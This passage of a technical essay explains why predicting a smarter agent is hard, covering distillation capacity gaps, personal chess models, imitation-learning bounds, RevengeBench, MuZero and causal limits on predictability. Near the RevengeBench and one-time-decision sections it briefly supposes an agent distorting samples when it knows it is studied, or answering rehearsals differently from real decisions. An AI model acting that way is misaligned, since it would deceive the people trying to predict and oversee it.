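Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that models must learn the target's general habits before any inside information helps, and learning those habits takes longer on a varied task.

Other results are also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict it more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula applied to the numerical encoding of the prompt matched models' performance in several self-knowledge tests. If such a formula is enough to pass a test, passing it is poor evidence that the model consulted its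 own workings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) objects that an imitator trained on a limited set of examples, like Binder's second model, is a weak opponent. The levelling-off at 35.2 percent partly answers this objection, but only for one pair of models.

The most plausible reading of these experiments is that a predictor benefits from resembling its target, most of all when labels are few and the behaviour is quick to simulate. None of these experiments had a model predict a far more capable one. A much smarter agent may well think in ways the predictor doesn't, and resemblance would then help little.

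### When the teacher is too strong

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Beyond some point, a better teacher often produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers then measured each student's cross-entropy loss on real text, where lower is better. They fitted the results with the formula

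L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached if trained on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data.

Everything after the plus sign represents the student's failure to copy the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and grows as the teacher gets better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 while the copying error rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The student improves from 2.70 to 2.55. If the teacher then improves to 2.3 but the copying error doubles to 0.30, the student slips back to 2.60. (Some students in the study ended up with a lower loss than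 their teachers. A sum of positive terms cannot reproduce that, so the formula is only approximate in those cases.)

The formula omits the teacher's size and training length because both affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore be too strong for a larger student trained briefly. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in learning capacity, of which size is only one part. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier stated the rule in terms of size, finding that the best teacher was about two and a half times as large as the student.

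The student's agreement with its teacher is more relevant to predicting smarter agents than its loss on text. Busbridge and colleagues also measured this agreement, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value when the teacher's probabilities are the label. In every case the divergence grew as the teacher improved, so students got worse at predicting their teachers even over the range in which better teachers still made them better at predicting text.

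In chess, Ruoss and colleagues trained their smallest transformer on Stockfish labels at four time limits, from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds per evaluation, and tested how well each network predicted Stockfish's top move at the same limit. Accuracy was 62.2 percent at the shortest limit and 63.0 percent at the longest, so ten times as much search time did not make Stockfish harder to predict. It didn't make the networks better at puzzles either, with scores staying between 83 and 86 percent. The longer searches may have given more consistent evaluations, which offset any difficulty added by the extra depth, or the extra time may have changed too few moves to matter.

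### A teacher that improves with the learner

Expert iteration avoids a large initial gap because its teacher is always the current learner plus a fixed amount of search. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, never had to copy the final program from scratch. Its training labels also partly reflected its own predictions before search, whereas an outside teacher's answers don't depend on the student's predictions.

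Even a fixed amount of search can make a system much stronger than its network alone, as AlphaGo Zero's final tests showed. But the search uses the network to evaluate positions, so if the network stops improving, the search results it is trained to predict soon stop improving too. An outside agent can keep getting stronger whether or not the predictor keeps up.

People who distil models can respond to the capacity gap by choosing a weaker teacher or, with enough data, by training without one, since Busbridge and colleagues found that learning directly from text eventually matches or beats distillation. Neither option helps someone predict a particular strong agent, which takes a more capable predictor or more labels. The formula assumes that a student with unlimited capacity and data could match any teacher, so the capacity gap limits particular students and gives no reason to think that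 a strong agent is unpredictable in principle.

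## What labels the learner gets, and where

More labels can partly make up for a predictor's limited capacity, and AlphaGo Zero's network had an unusually good supply. It trained on about 6.3 billion examples, counting repeats. The program could label any position, including those that arose from the network's own mistakes. For the first 30 moves of each game, the label gave a probability for every legal move, whereas an outside agent usually shows only the move it made.

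These advantages of number, place and form can come apart, and researchers have studied learners that had some of them without the others.

### Modelling one chess player

Online chess gives researchers some of the longest records of individual people's decisions. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) used games from Lichess to predict the moves of particular players of ordinary strength. They started with Maia, a network built like AlphaZero's and trained on millions of games to predict the moves of human players in general. They then trained it further on one person's games and tested it on that person's other games. The test left out the first five moves by each side, which players often repeat.

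The table compares the personal models with the version of Maia trained on players of the nearest rating. Each row covers a different group of players.

| Games the player had played | Maia's top-move accuracy | Personal model's top-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

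With 1,000 games the personal models did worse than the general one, probably because they overfitted. With 5,000 games they did better, and accuracy was still rising at 40,000. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, and playing that many takes about 1,000 hours. AlphaGo Zero's longest run produced 29 million games, over 700 times as many as the most active group in the table. It had labels for both sides of every game.

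Most of the personal models' accuracy came from other people's games. Training Maia further on even 40,000 games by one person raised its accuracy by only about five percentage points, and models that started from random weights did significantly worse.

Those few points of accuracy were enough to identify players. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could pick the right person out of 400 candidates 98 percent of the time by checking whose personal model predicted the most moves. This works because the small edge adds up over thousands of moves, though it improves the prediction of any single move only slightly.

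More data would not remove all the remaining misses, because the same person may choose differently when the same position comes up again. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and also presents a system that can start with far fewer games. The system first trains on "prototype" players who have long records and cover every level of strength. For a new player, a second network examines a few of their games and finds the prototypes who play most like them. The system then starts from a blend of those prototypes and adjusts it to fit the new player's moves.

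With about 20 games, this system reached 53.2 percent accuracy, compared with 51.5 percent for the general model. The earlier method got the same gain from 5,000 games. Without the prototypes, the same 20 games added only 0.4 points. Increasing the number of games from 20 to 500 with the prototypes also added only 0.4 points. A few games seem mainly to help the system identify which familiar kind of player it is dealing with. That would help much less with an unfamiliar kind of agent, and a player far stronger than all the prototypes could be one.

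There is little evidence about very strong players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues got smaller gains in preliminary attempts to model grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary chess engines already predict well. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tried to model 16 twentieth-century chess champions. Training on each champion's games raised average accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent.

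The small gain may be due more to the method than to the champions' strength. Sogliuzzo and colleagues adjusted only the numbers that represent the individual player, without training on prototypes first, and Tang and colleagues gained about as little when they did the same with ordinary players. Adding a tree search of 100 simulations lowered the model's accuracy in predicting the champions' moves to 26.3 percent. The search improved a separate measure of playing style, but the researchers warn that part of this improvement could be an artefact of how they calculated the measure.

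### Learning only from positions the expert reaches

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The learner gets a record of the positions an expert reached and the choices it made there, and trains to reproduce those choices. When the learner acts for itself, one mistake can take it to a position the expert never reached, where it has no labels and is more likely to make another.

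Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the positions that the expert reaches. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil.

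Now suppose instead that the learner disagrees with probability ε in the positions that it reaches itself. The excess cost is then at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first.

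With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the highest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. With u = 1, the second bound is 1. The first bound is a worst case, but even a simple example can produce many mistakes. Suppose a cloned learner has a 1 percent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that wrong. It has a 63 percent chance of making a mistake at some point, and on average it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong.

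To get labels in the positions the learner reaches, Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on its choices.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each position it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

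In a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, a learner that cloned a human driver kept falling off, and more data did not help. The human's laps were all much alike, so they contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its driver no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached them, so the learner had never seen what to do when it was right next to one.

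*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar benefit in optimisation problems. Repeatedly querying the expert lowered costs for every type of expert tested, and it helped most when the expert had information the learner lacked.

Expert iteration has this advantage built in because the positions come from the learner's own games. Anthony and colleagues point out that their method becomes DAgger if it keeps all its old labels and the expert never improves. Their Hex network gained 120 Elo points from further training, but that gain combines the effect of labeling positions from the network's own play with the effect of making the dataset four times as large.

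### A smaller gap than the bounds suggest

The bounds make behaviour cloning look much worse than DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the difference came from how earlier work had analysed cloning.

Their argument follows whole attempts at a task. Until the first disagreement, the learner and a deterministic expert are on the same path. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. Cloning can keep this chance low if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy when the label is a single move. Given n complete demonstrations, the excess cost is at most

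8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total cost, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the learner could end up with. The number of steps matters only through R. If each step can cost up to 1, R is at most T, so the bound grows as T and not as T².

The guarantee requires that one of the learner's possible policies matches the expert exactly. It is most useful when the learner uses the same network at every step, as most do, because |Π| could otherwise grow quickly with T. For experts that choose partly at random, the error can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of querying the expert can improve on these rates without further assumptions about the learner's policies.

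The exact-match requirement is hard to meet when the expert is much smarter than the learner. If the learner can only approximate the expert, the old dependence on T can return.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that are too simple to copy their expert. Its method, OVI, queries the expert in positions the learner reaches. The learner must be able to represent how valuable each action is when the expert takes over afterwards, but it doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, OVI beat both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The paper also proves that learners with only a fixed record of the expert's choices cannot have the same guarantee.

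Querying therefore seems most valuable when the expert is too complex to copy. But OVI matches the expert's results without necessarily matching its choices, so it could produce a learner that performs as well as a smarter agent but still can't predict what that agent will do.

### Forecasting without acting

All of these bounds concern a learner that acts in the expert's place, whereas a forecaster only watches the agent. The forecaster sees the position the agent actually reached before making each forecast, so one wrong forecast does not cause another. If the forecaster is wrong with probability ε = 0.01 in the positions the agent reaches, the expected number of wrong forecasts in T = 100 steps is Tε = 1. A record of the agent's own choices is therefore the right kind of training data, and DAgger is unnecessary.

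Forecasting is also harder than imitation because a forecaster has to name the exact move the opponent plays, whereas an imitator can play a different move that is just as good.

Mistakes also compound when a forecast covers several steps, because later predictions depend on earlier ones. The best personal chess models were 58 percent accurate. If their errors were independent, they would predict five of a player's moves in a row correctly only about 7 percent of the time, even if they were given the opponent's replies. Ross and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in handwriting recognition, where a program read words letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. When the program trained with the correct previous letter, it read 83.6 percent of letters correctly. Training it on its own guesses with DAgger raised this to 85.5 percent.

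A forecaster may also need labels from other situations if someone acts on its forecasts. A chess player could use forecasts of an opponent's moves to steer the opponent into unusual positions, where the opponent's past games would be a poor guide.

### A single move or a probability for every move

In the Hex experiments, a network played better when its labels were the search's simulation shares than when they were only the chosen moves. The two kinds of label differ in how they treat close decisions. With the chosen move, a*, as the label, the loss is

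−log p(a*)

and with each move's share of the search's 10,000 simulations as the label, it is

−Σ (n(a)/10,000) · log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and n(a) is the number of simulations that tried it.

Suppose the search gives 5,100 simulations to move A and 4,900 to move B. One network gives A a probability of 90 percent and B 10 percent, and a second network does the reverse. If the label is the chosen move, A, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so training penalizes the second network much more heavily. If the label is each move's share of the simulations, the losses are 1.18 and 1.23, which are close because the search split its simulations almost evenly. Training can then concentrate on positions where the choice of move matters more.

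The network trained on the richer labels was 50 Elo points stronger than the other network, give or take 13, for an expected score of about 57 percent against it. But the two networks correctly predicted the search's move about equally often.

They would matter more to a forecaster who wants reliable probabilities. If an outside agent chooses partly at random, each move is a single sample. Estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 observations of the same position, and chess players rarely provide that many. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' data, once each side had made 15 moves, only 0.02 percent of positions had also appeared in the player's training games. The predictor therefore has to combine evidence from similar positions, which requires working out which positions the agent treats as similar. If the agent always makes the same choice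 in a given position, one observation is enough to identify that choice, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to choosing something else.

Language model developers can get detailed labels where a student needs them. Viano and colleagues cite 2025 work on distillation by Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point in them. This combines DAgger's choice of positions with the richer labels. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which someone who sees only an agent's actions does not have.

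### Reconstructing a hidden strategy through experiments

A learner may be able to provoke an agent but not choose exactly what position to put it in. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in this situation. The targets were 75 game-playing programs, 15 for each of five games, which other language models had written for an earlier tournament. The games included poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid.

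In each of five rounds, the learner sees the target play 20 opponents and can write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to draw out informative behaviour. It then submits a program meant to behave like the target. The researchers run this program in positions that the target reached in other games, and measure how far its actions are from the target's on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips where the target bet 100 counts as a small error, and folding there as a complete one.

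The learner starts from a simple program, and its score is the percentage of the gap between that program and the target that it closes. Twelve models scored between 34 percent (GPT-oss-120b) and 72 percent (GPT-5). In a separate test with better coding tools and more reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 83 percent. The strongest models reproduced up to 7 of the 75 targets almost perfectly. More capable models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

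Stronger targets were no harder to reconstruct; the correlation between playing strength and difficulty was only 0.10. But this is weak evidence about smarter agents, because the targets were all among the best in their game, had similar ratings, and were no longer than 443 lines of code. The learners may have been able to understand their strategies easily.

Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without probes, and only two improved on average with them. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from the target fell from 0.26 to 0.20 with probes, and GPT-5's fell from 0.16 to 0.15. GPT-5 designed probes that would survive for a long time and lead the target into varied positions, while weaker models often submitted probes that did nothing.

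In theory, a learner can learn more from one well-chosen position than from any number of ordinary ones. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two possible experts and one position that would reveal which of them the learner is facing. Neither expert ever goes there, so a record of their past choices never includes it, and DAgger doesn't direct the learner to it. A learner that deliberately goes there immediately finds out which expert it is facing. The programs in RevengeBench may have shown most of their rules in normal play, which would leave less for the probes to discover.

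The researchers also tested whether a reconstruction helps to beat the target. Five language models wrote programs to play against 20 of the targets. The models were given the rules of the game alone, the rules and the reconstructed program, or the rules and the target's real code. Every model won least often with the rules alone, more often with the reconstruction, and most often with the real code. So an imperfect prediction can be useful, although the researchers had chosen the targets with the most accurate reconstructions. Models that did badly without information about their opponent gained the most from it. GPT-5's advantage from this information faded over the rounds, as it used the results of its games to learn how to win.

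None of the targets changed its strategy in response to the probes or tried to mislead the learner. Researchers who attacked strong Go programs relied on similarly free access to their targets. An agent that knew someone was studying it could distort the samples it gave.

### A new agent and a decision that comes once

A new agent that is smarter than its predictor may have only a short record, or none. Tang and colleagues' method can start from 20 games because it has already learned from many similar players. Before a new kind of agent has acted, the closest available examples may all come from weaker agents.

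Even a long record may contain little evidence about the choices that matter most. The error rate ε is an average over the kinds of position in the data. A forecaster might watch an agent make thousands of routine purchases for a company and then have to predict whether the agent will sell the company. Even if the forecaster was right about 99 percent of the purchases, it could be wrong about the sale, and the record would contain no earlier sale to learn from.

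DAgger would deal with this by asking the agent what it would do in such a position before the position arises. That works for a tree search, because the search does the same calculation whether or not the game is real. Another agent may respond differently to a hypothetical question or a rehearsal than to the real decision. If the predictor can't rely on the agent's answer, the first trustworthy label is the decision itself, which comes too late to help forecast that decision.

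## Knowing the same world as the agent being predicted

A predictor that has no labels for a new kind of situation may still be able to work out an agent's choice from what each option would lead to. Game programs can always try this, because the rules of Go or chess give the consequences of every legal move, including moves nobody has ever played.

### Where the rules enter the search

Both players in these games see the whole board, so neither has information that the other lacks. They also agree on which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. AlphaZero's search uses this shared knowledge at every step of a simulation. It picks a legal move, then uses the rules to find the next position and check whether the game is over. If it is, the rules also determine the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert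 and colleagues, 2017) scores a draw as 0.

Suppose a chess program had one rule wrong and let pawns capture straight ahead. Its search would find good moves for that slightly different game, and its network could learn to predict the search very accurately. But the network would mispredict players of ordinary chess whenever a pawn capture mattered. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the program would play its training games by the same wrong rule.

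AlphaZero's search also needs changes when players see different things, as in most card games. *MAPLE* (2026) describes one such change. The program samples several complete positions that might be the real one, searches each as if everything were visible, and averages the resulting move probabilities.

### A learned model in place of the rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without a copy of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) identifies three places where AlphaZero's search relied on the rules and describes what MuZero does instead.

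| What the search needs to know | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What a move leads to | The rules compute the next position | A network predicts the next internal state |
| Which moves are possible | The rules list them in every position | The real game lists them for the current position only; deeper in the search, the network has learned to avoid moves that never occur |
| Whether the game is over, and who won | The rules end the simulation and give the result | The search can run on past the end, and the network predicts the winner |

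The learned environment model has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o)  
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)  
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the program's observations, o, into an internal state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. The function g takes a state and a possible action aᵏ and predicts the next state and any immediate reward rᵏ, such as points in a video game. The function f gives move probabilities and a value for a state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

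To train the model, the program takes part of a game it has played and runs the model forward five steps, using the moves actually made. It then compares the model's predictions with the search's move probabilities, the rewards and the eventual result. The model's internal states only have to contain whatever helps with those predictions, so they need not resemble a board.

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. It also matched a search that used the exact rules when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. More search helped much less in Atari video games, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in those games.

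So a program can do without a copy of the rules if it can practise enough in the same environment. MuZero still needed the real game to determine the winner of each training game, and it could play as many games as its programmers had computing time for.

MuZero's model can be quite wrong without doing much harm. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained much smaller versions of MuZero with a decoder, which turns the internal states back into pictures of the board or screen. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the pictures were good for a few steps ahead but blurry after 20. The Gomoku search also included impossible positions, such as some with a stone placed on an occupied point and some that came after a player had already won.

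Guei and colleagues found that errors in Go partly cancelled out because the search averages many value estimates, some too high and others too low. More search kept improving play in both board games, but in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors built up.

### Errors away from familiar play

A predictor facing a smarter agent needs a model that works for play unlike its own. He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward that the model predicted with the total that the same actions earned in the real task:

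error = | Σ γᵏ · r(k) − Σ γᵏ · r̂(k) |

Here r(k) is the real reward k steps into the sequence and r̂(k) is the predicted one. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

When the actions came from the agent's own current play, the model's error was close to zero over the shortest sequences and grew with length. Over 50 steps it was much larger than over the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues then ranked sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found that the model's errors were larger for the less likely sequences.

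They also saved copies of each program at different stages of training and used the model from one stage to judge the play from another. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better play. Breakout did not show this clearly, perhaps because five steps were too few for the rewards to differ. The researchers gave the early models the later players' actions, so the models only had to predict how well those actions would turn out.

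This complicates Vingean uncertainty, which depends on trusting the smarter agent's competence. A predictor that evaluates each move with its own faulty model may predict that a stronger player's best moves will fail.

In normal use, MuZero's policy network hides much of this weakness. He and colleagues showed this by running the search with equal probabilities for every action instead of the network's probabilities. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so the results depended more directly on the model. This unguided search did much worse with the learned model than with the real simulator, and it failed in Lunar Lander.

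In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the network's preferences made a bigger difference to searches with the learned model than to searches with the real simulator. The preferences mainly save time when the simulator is exact. With a learned model, they also seem to help by keeping the search among actions that the agent often takes, which the model has been trained on most.

This protection works when a program chooses its own moves, because it can keep to sequences it models well. An outside agent has no reason to keep to those sequences, and a stronger one may often choose sequences that the predictor assigns low probability and models badly.

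### An agent whose beliefs are unknown

MuZero can correct its model by playing more games. An observer of an outside agent has a further difficulty, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about the world and the observer sees only the results. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much the observer can infer from those results.

They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if it is right about the effects of every decision there:

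P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables that matter, such as a patient's blood pressure and recovery. P_d gives their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d gives the agent's beliefs about them. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, Y, under its internal model, where Y lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an intervention fixes a variable Z at the value z. The agent knows about the change, but the observer has never seen it act under these conditions. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

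Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives an exact test for weak predictability. It amounts to working out the lowest and highest expected utility that the agent's model could give each decision after the change. If c is the situation in which the agent has to decide, these are

low(d) = M_d / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))  
high(d) = (M_d + 1 − P_d(z)) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

where M_d = E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z), the average utility when c and z occur together, multiplied by how often they do. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

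low(d) > high(d*)

The least favorable estimate for d must be better than the most favorable estimate for d*. The uncertainty comes from the term 1 − P_d(z), the share of observed cases in which Z had a value other than z. The record does not show how those cases would have gone with Z fixed at z.

### Two models that fit the same patients

A medical AI described by Bellot and colleagues shows how the test works. It must treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level, and it has two treatments, called A and B here. There are five equally common types of patient. Only types 1 and 4 would have that blood pressure without the other drug.

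The table shows who does well, with the result of treatment A before the result of treatment B.

| Patient type | Without the drug (observed) | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
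| Share doing well | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit everything in the observed column. They agree about types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change their blood pressure. They disagree about the other three types, whom nobody has seen at that blood pressure. An AI with model 1 would choose treatment B, and an AI with model 2 would choose treatment A.

The AI has no other information about each patient, so the formulas become simple. For treatment A, 20 percent of patients certainly do well (type 4) and the 60 percent in types 2, 3 and 5 are unknown, so its low value is 0.2 and its high value is 0.8. For treatment B, types 1 and 4 certainly do well, so the values are 0.4 and 1.0. Then

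low(B) − high(A) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4  
low(A) − high(B) = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these differences is above zero. Both are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The observations tighten the bounds, which would both be −1 without them, but not enough to exclude a choice.

Recording more patients of the same kind would not help, because the observer in the example already has the exact probabilities. More intelligence would not help either, because the theorem's limit applies to any observer with this evidence.

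### When an observer can rule out some choices

In an example like this one, with no further information about each patient, the test can succeed only if P_A(z) + P_B(z) is greater than 1. If neither treatment affects blood pressure, this means that more than half of the observed patients must already have the level that the drug produces. In the medical example only 40 percent did, so no pattern of results could have made the test succeed.

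Suppose instead that 90 percent had that blood pressure, and that 80 percent of all patients had it and did well on treatment B, while 40 percent had it and did well on treatment A. The low value for B is 0.8, and the high value for A is 0.4 plus the unknown 0.1, or 0.5. The observer can therefore rule out A, and since there are only two treatments, the AI is strongly predictable.

Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from several environments also tightens the bounds if the agent is grounded in all of them. Knowledge of causes can tighten them too, for instance if the observer knows that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery once some third variable is taken into account. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, they cannot use any record of past behaviour to rule out any decision.

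The assumptions favor the observer. They require the agent to understand the observed environment perfectly and always pick what it rates best. The observer must see how well each decision served the agent's goal and have data on every decision, including those the agent would normally avoid. Bellot and colleagues show that predictions get weaker when these assumptions hold only approximately. If the AI's beliefs can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the two bounds in the medical example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the recorded one at least 90 percent of the time when a patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.

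However, the theorem does not let the observer use independent knowledge of the new conditions. An observer who knew what the drug does to each type of patient, and could assume the AI knew it too, would only have to work out which treatment is better. In this respect, a well-informed agent may be easier to predict than one with unusual mistaken beliefs. The rules of Go give players this kind of shared knowledge for every position.

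### An expert who sees more than the imitator

An agent may also know something about the particular case that the predictor cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film traffic from above. The footage shows where the cars are and how fast they move, but not the tail lights that drivers use to decide when to slow down.

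In the simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. Z is what the drone sees, L is the tail light of the car in front, X is the driver's action, and Y is how well that action turns out. U is a fair coin toss that the drone cannot see. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1.

L = Z ⊕ U  
X = Z ⊕ ¬L  
Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

Substituting the second line into the third gives Y = 1, so the driver always does well. Substituting the first line into the second gives X = ¬U, so the driver's action looks like a coin toss to the drone, whatever the traffic is doing. An imitator that copies these frequencies perfectly scores 0.5 on average, as does any other policy based on Z alone, because Y then equals X ⊕ U and the imitator's action is independent of U.

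Like RandomBlue, the imitator gets the probabilities right but does much worse than the original. Here the reason is missing information rather than limited computing power. A forecaster with the same footage would have a top-move accuracy of 50 percent, no matter how many hours of traffic it studied.

Unequal information doesn't always prevent imitation. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an imitator is guaranteed to match the expert's results if, given what the imitator sees, the other influences on the expert's action affect the outcome only through that action. If drivers reacted to the tail light but it had no other effect on safety or speed, an imitator could do just as well by taking each action as often as they did under the same visible conditions. A forecaster would still have trouble predicting each driver's action, because it would depend on the hidden light.

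An imitator may also be able to infer hidden information from what it observes. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an imitator that cannot see the speed limit and so cannot copy a driver who obeys it. But the speed limit normally stays the same for a while, and an imitator might infer it from the traffic. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that when later observations reveal the hidden context, a learner that is shown the expert's actions for situations the learner itself reaches (as in DAgger) can match or nearly match the expert's average performance over time. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that this analysis assumes the context is fixed throughout each attempt, but in the tail-light example there is a new coin toss every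 time.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a case with no such traces. If the hidden context affects how good an action is but not what happens next, and the learner knows nothing more about the context or the rewards, the expert's record is useless for imitation, and copying it could be catastrophic.

Unlike an imitator that must act alone, a forecaster can use the expert's recent actions as evidence. Someone watching a driver slow from 50 to 30 can guess that the speed limit has changed and predict that the driver will stay near 30 for the next few minutes. This helps only after the driver has reacted, so the forecaster would still fail to predict the initial braking.

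### Options missing from the list

The methods so far assume that the predictor is given the set of possible actions. A policy network has one output for each move, and even MuZero starts with a list of the buttons it can press. A network cannot give any probability to an action that has no output, so if the agent takes such an action, the predictor's cross-entropy loss is −log 0, which is infinite.

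Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, show how being unaware of one move can change a player's rational choice. Player A can stop the game, which gives both players 1 point, or pass the turn to player B, who then has two moves. The first gives A nothing and B 2 points. The second gives both players enough points that A should pass and B should choose it. If A is unaware of the second move, A expects to get nothing by passing and so stops the game. A's reasoning is sound given the moves A knows about, but A's prediction about B is wrong.

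A player who suspects that the list is incomplete can do better. Halpern and Rêgo let such a player add a "virtual" move for the opponent, which stands for something the player cannot describe, and guess the payoffs that would follow. They compare this to a chess program that stops searching at some depth and estimates the value of the position it has reached. In their war example, one side may seek peace because it believes that the enemy has some unknown technology. A player can therefore use a virtual move to make a sensible decision, or to forecast who will win, without predicting what the opponent will do.

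A predictor may have the right option on its list and still give it almost no probability if it doesn't understand how the option works. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. This person might see the point of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look useless to anyone who didn't know the facts that make it work.

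In narrow, closed domains, the list of possible actions is complete. A smarter Go player has the same legal moves as a weaker one. In noughts and crosses, people can also work out all the consequences of those moves. In chess, Halpern and Rêgo point out, players know all the legal moves but are unaware of most of their consequences. Yudkowsky similarly notes that a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it will not knock the board over.

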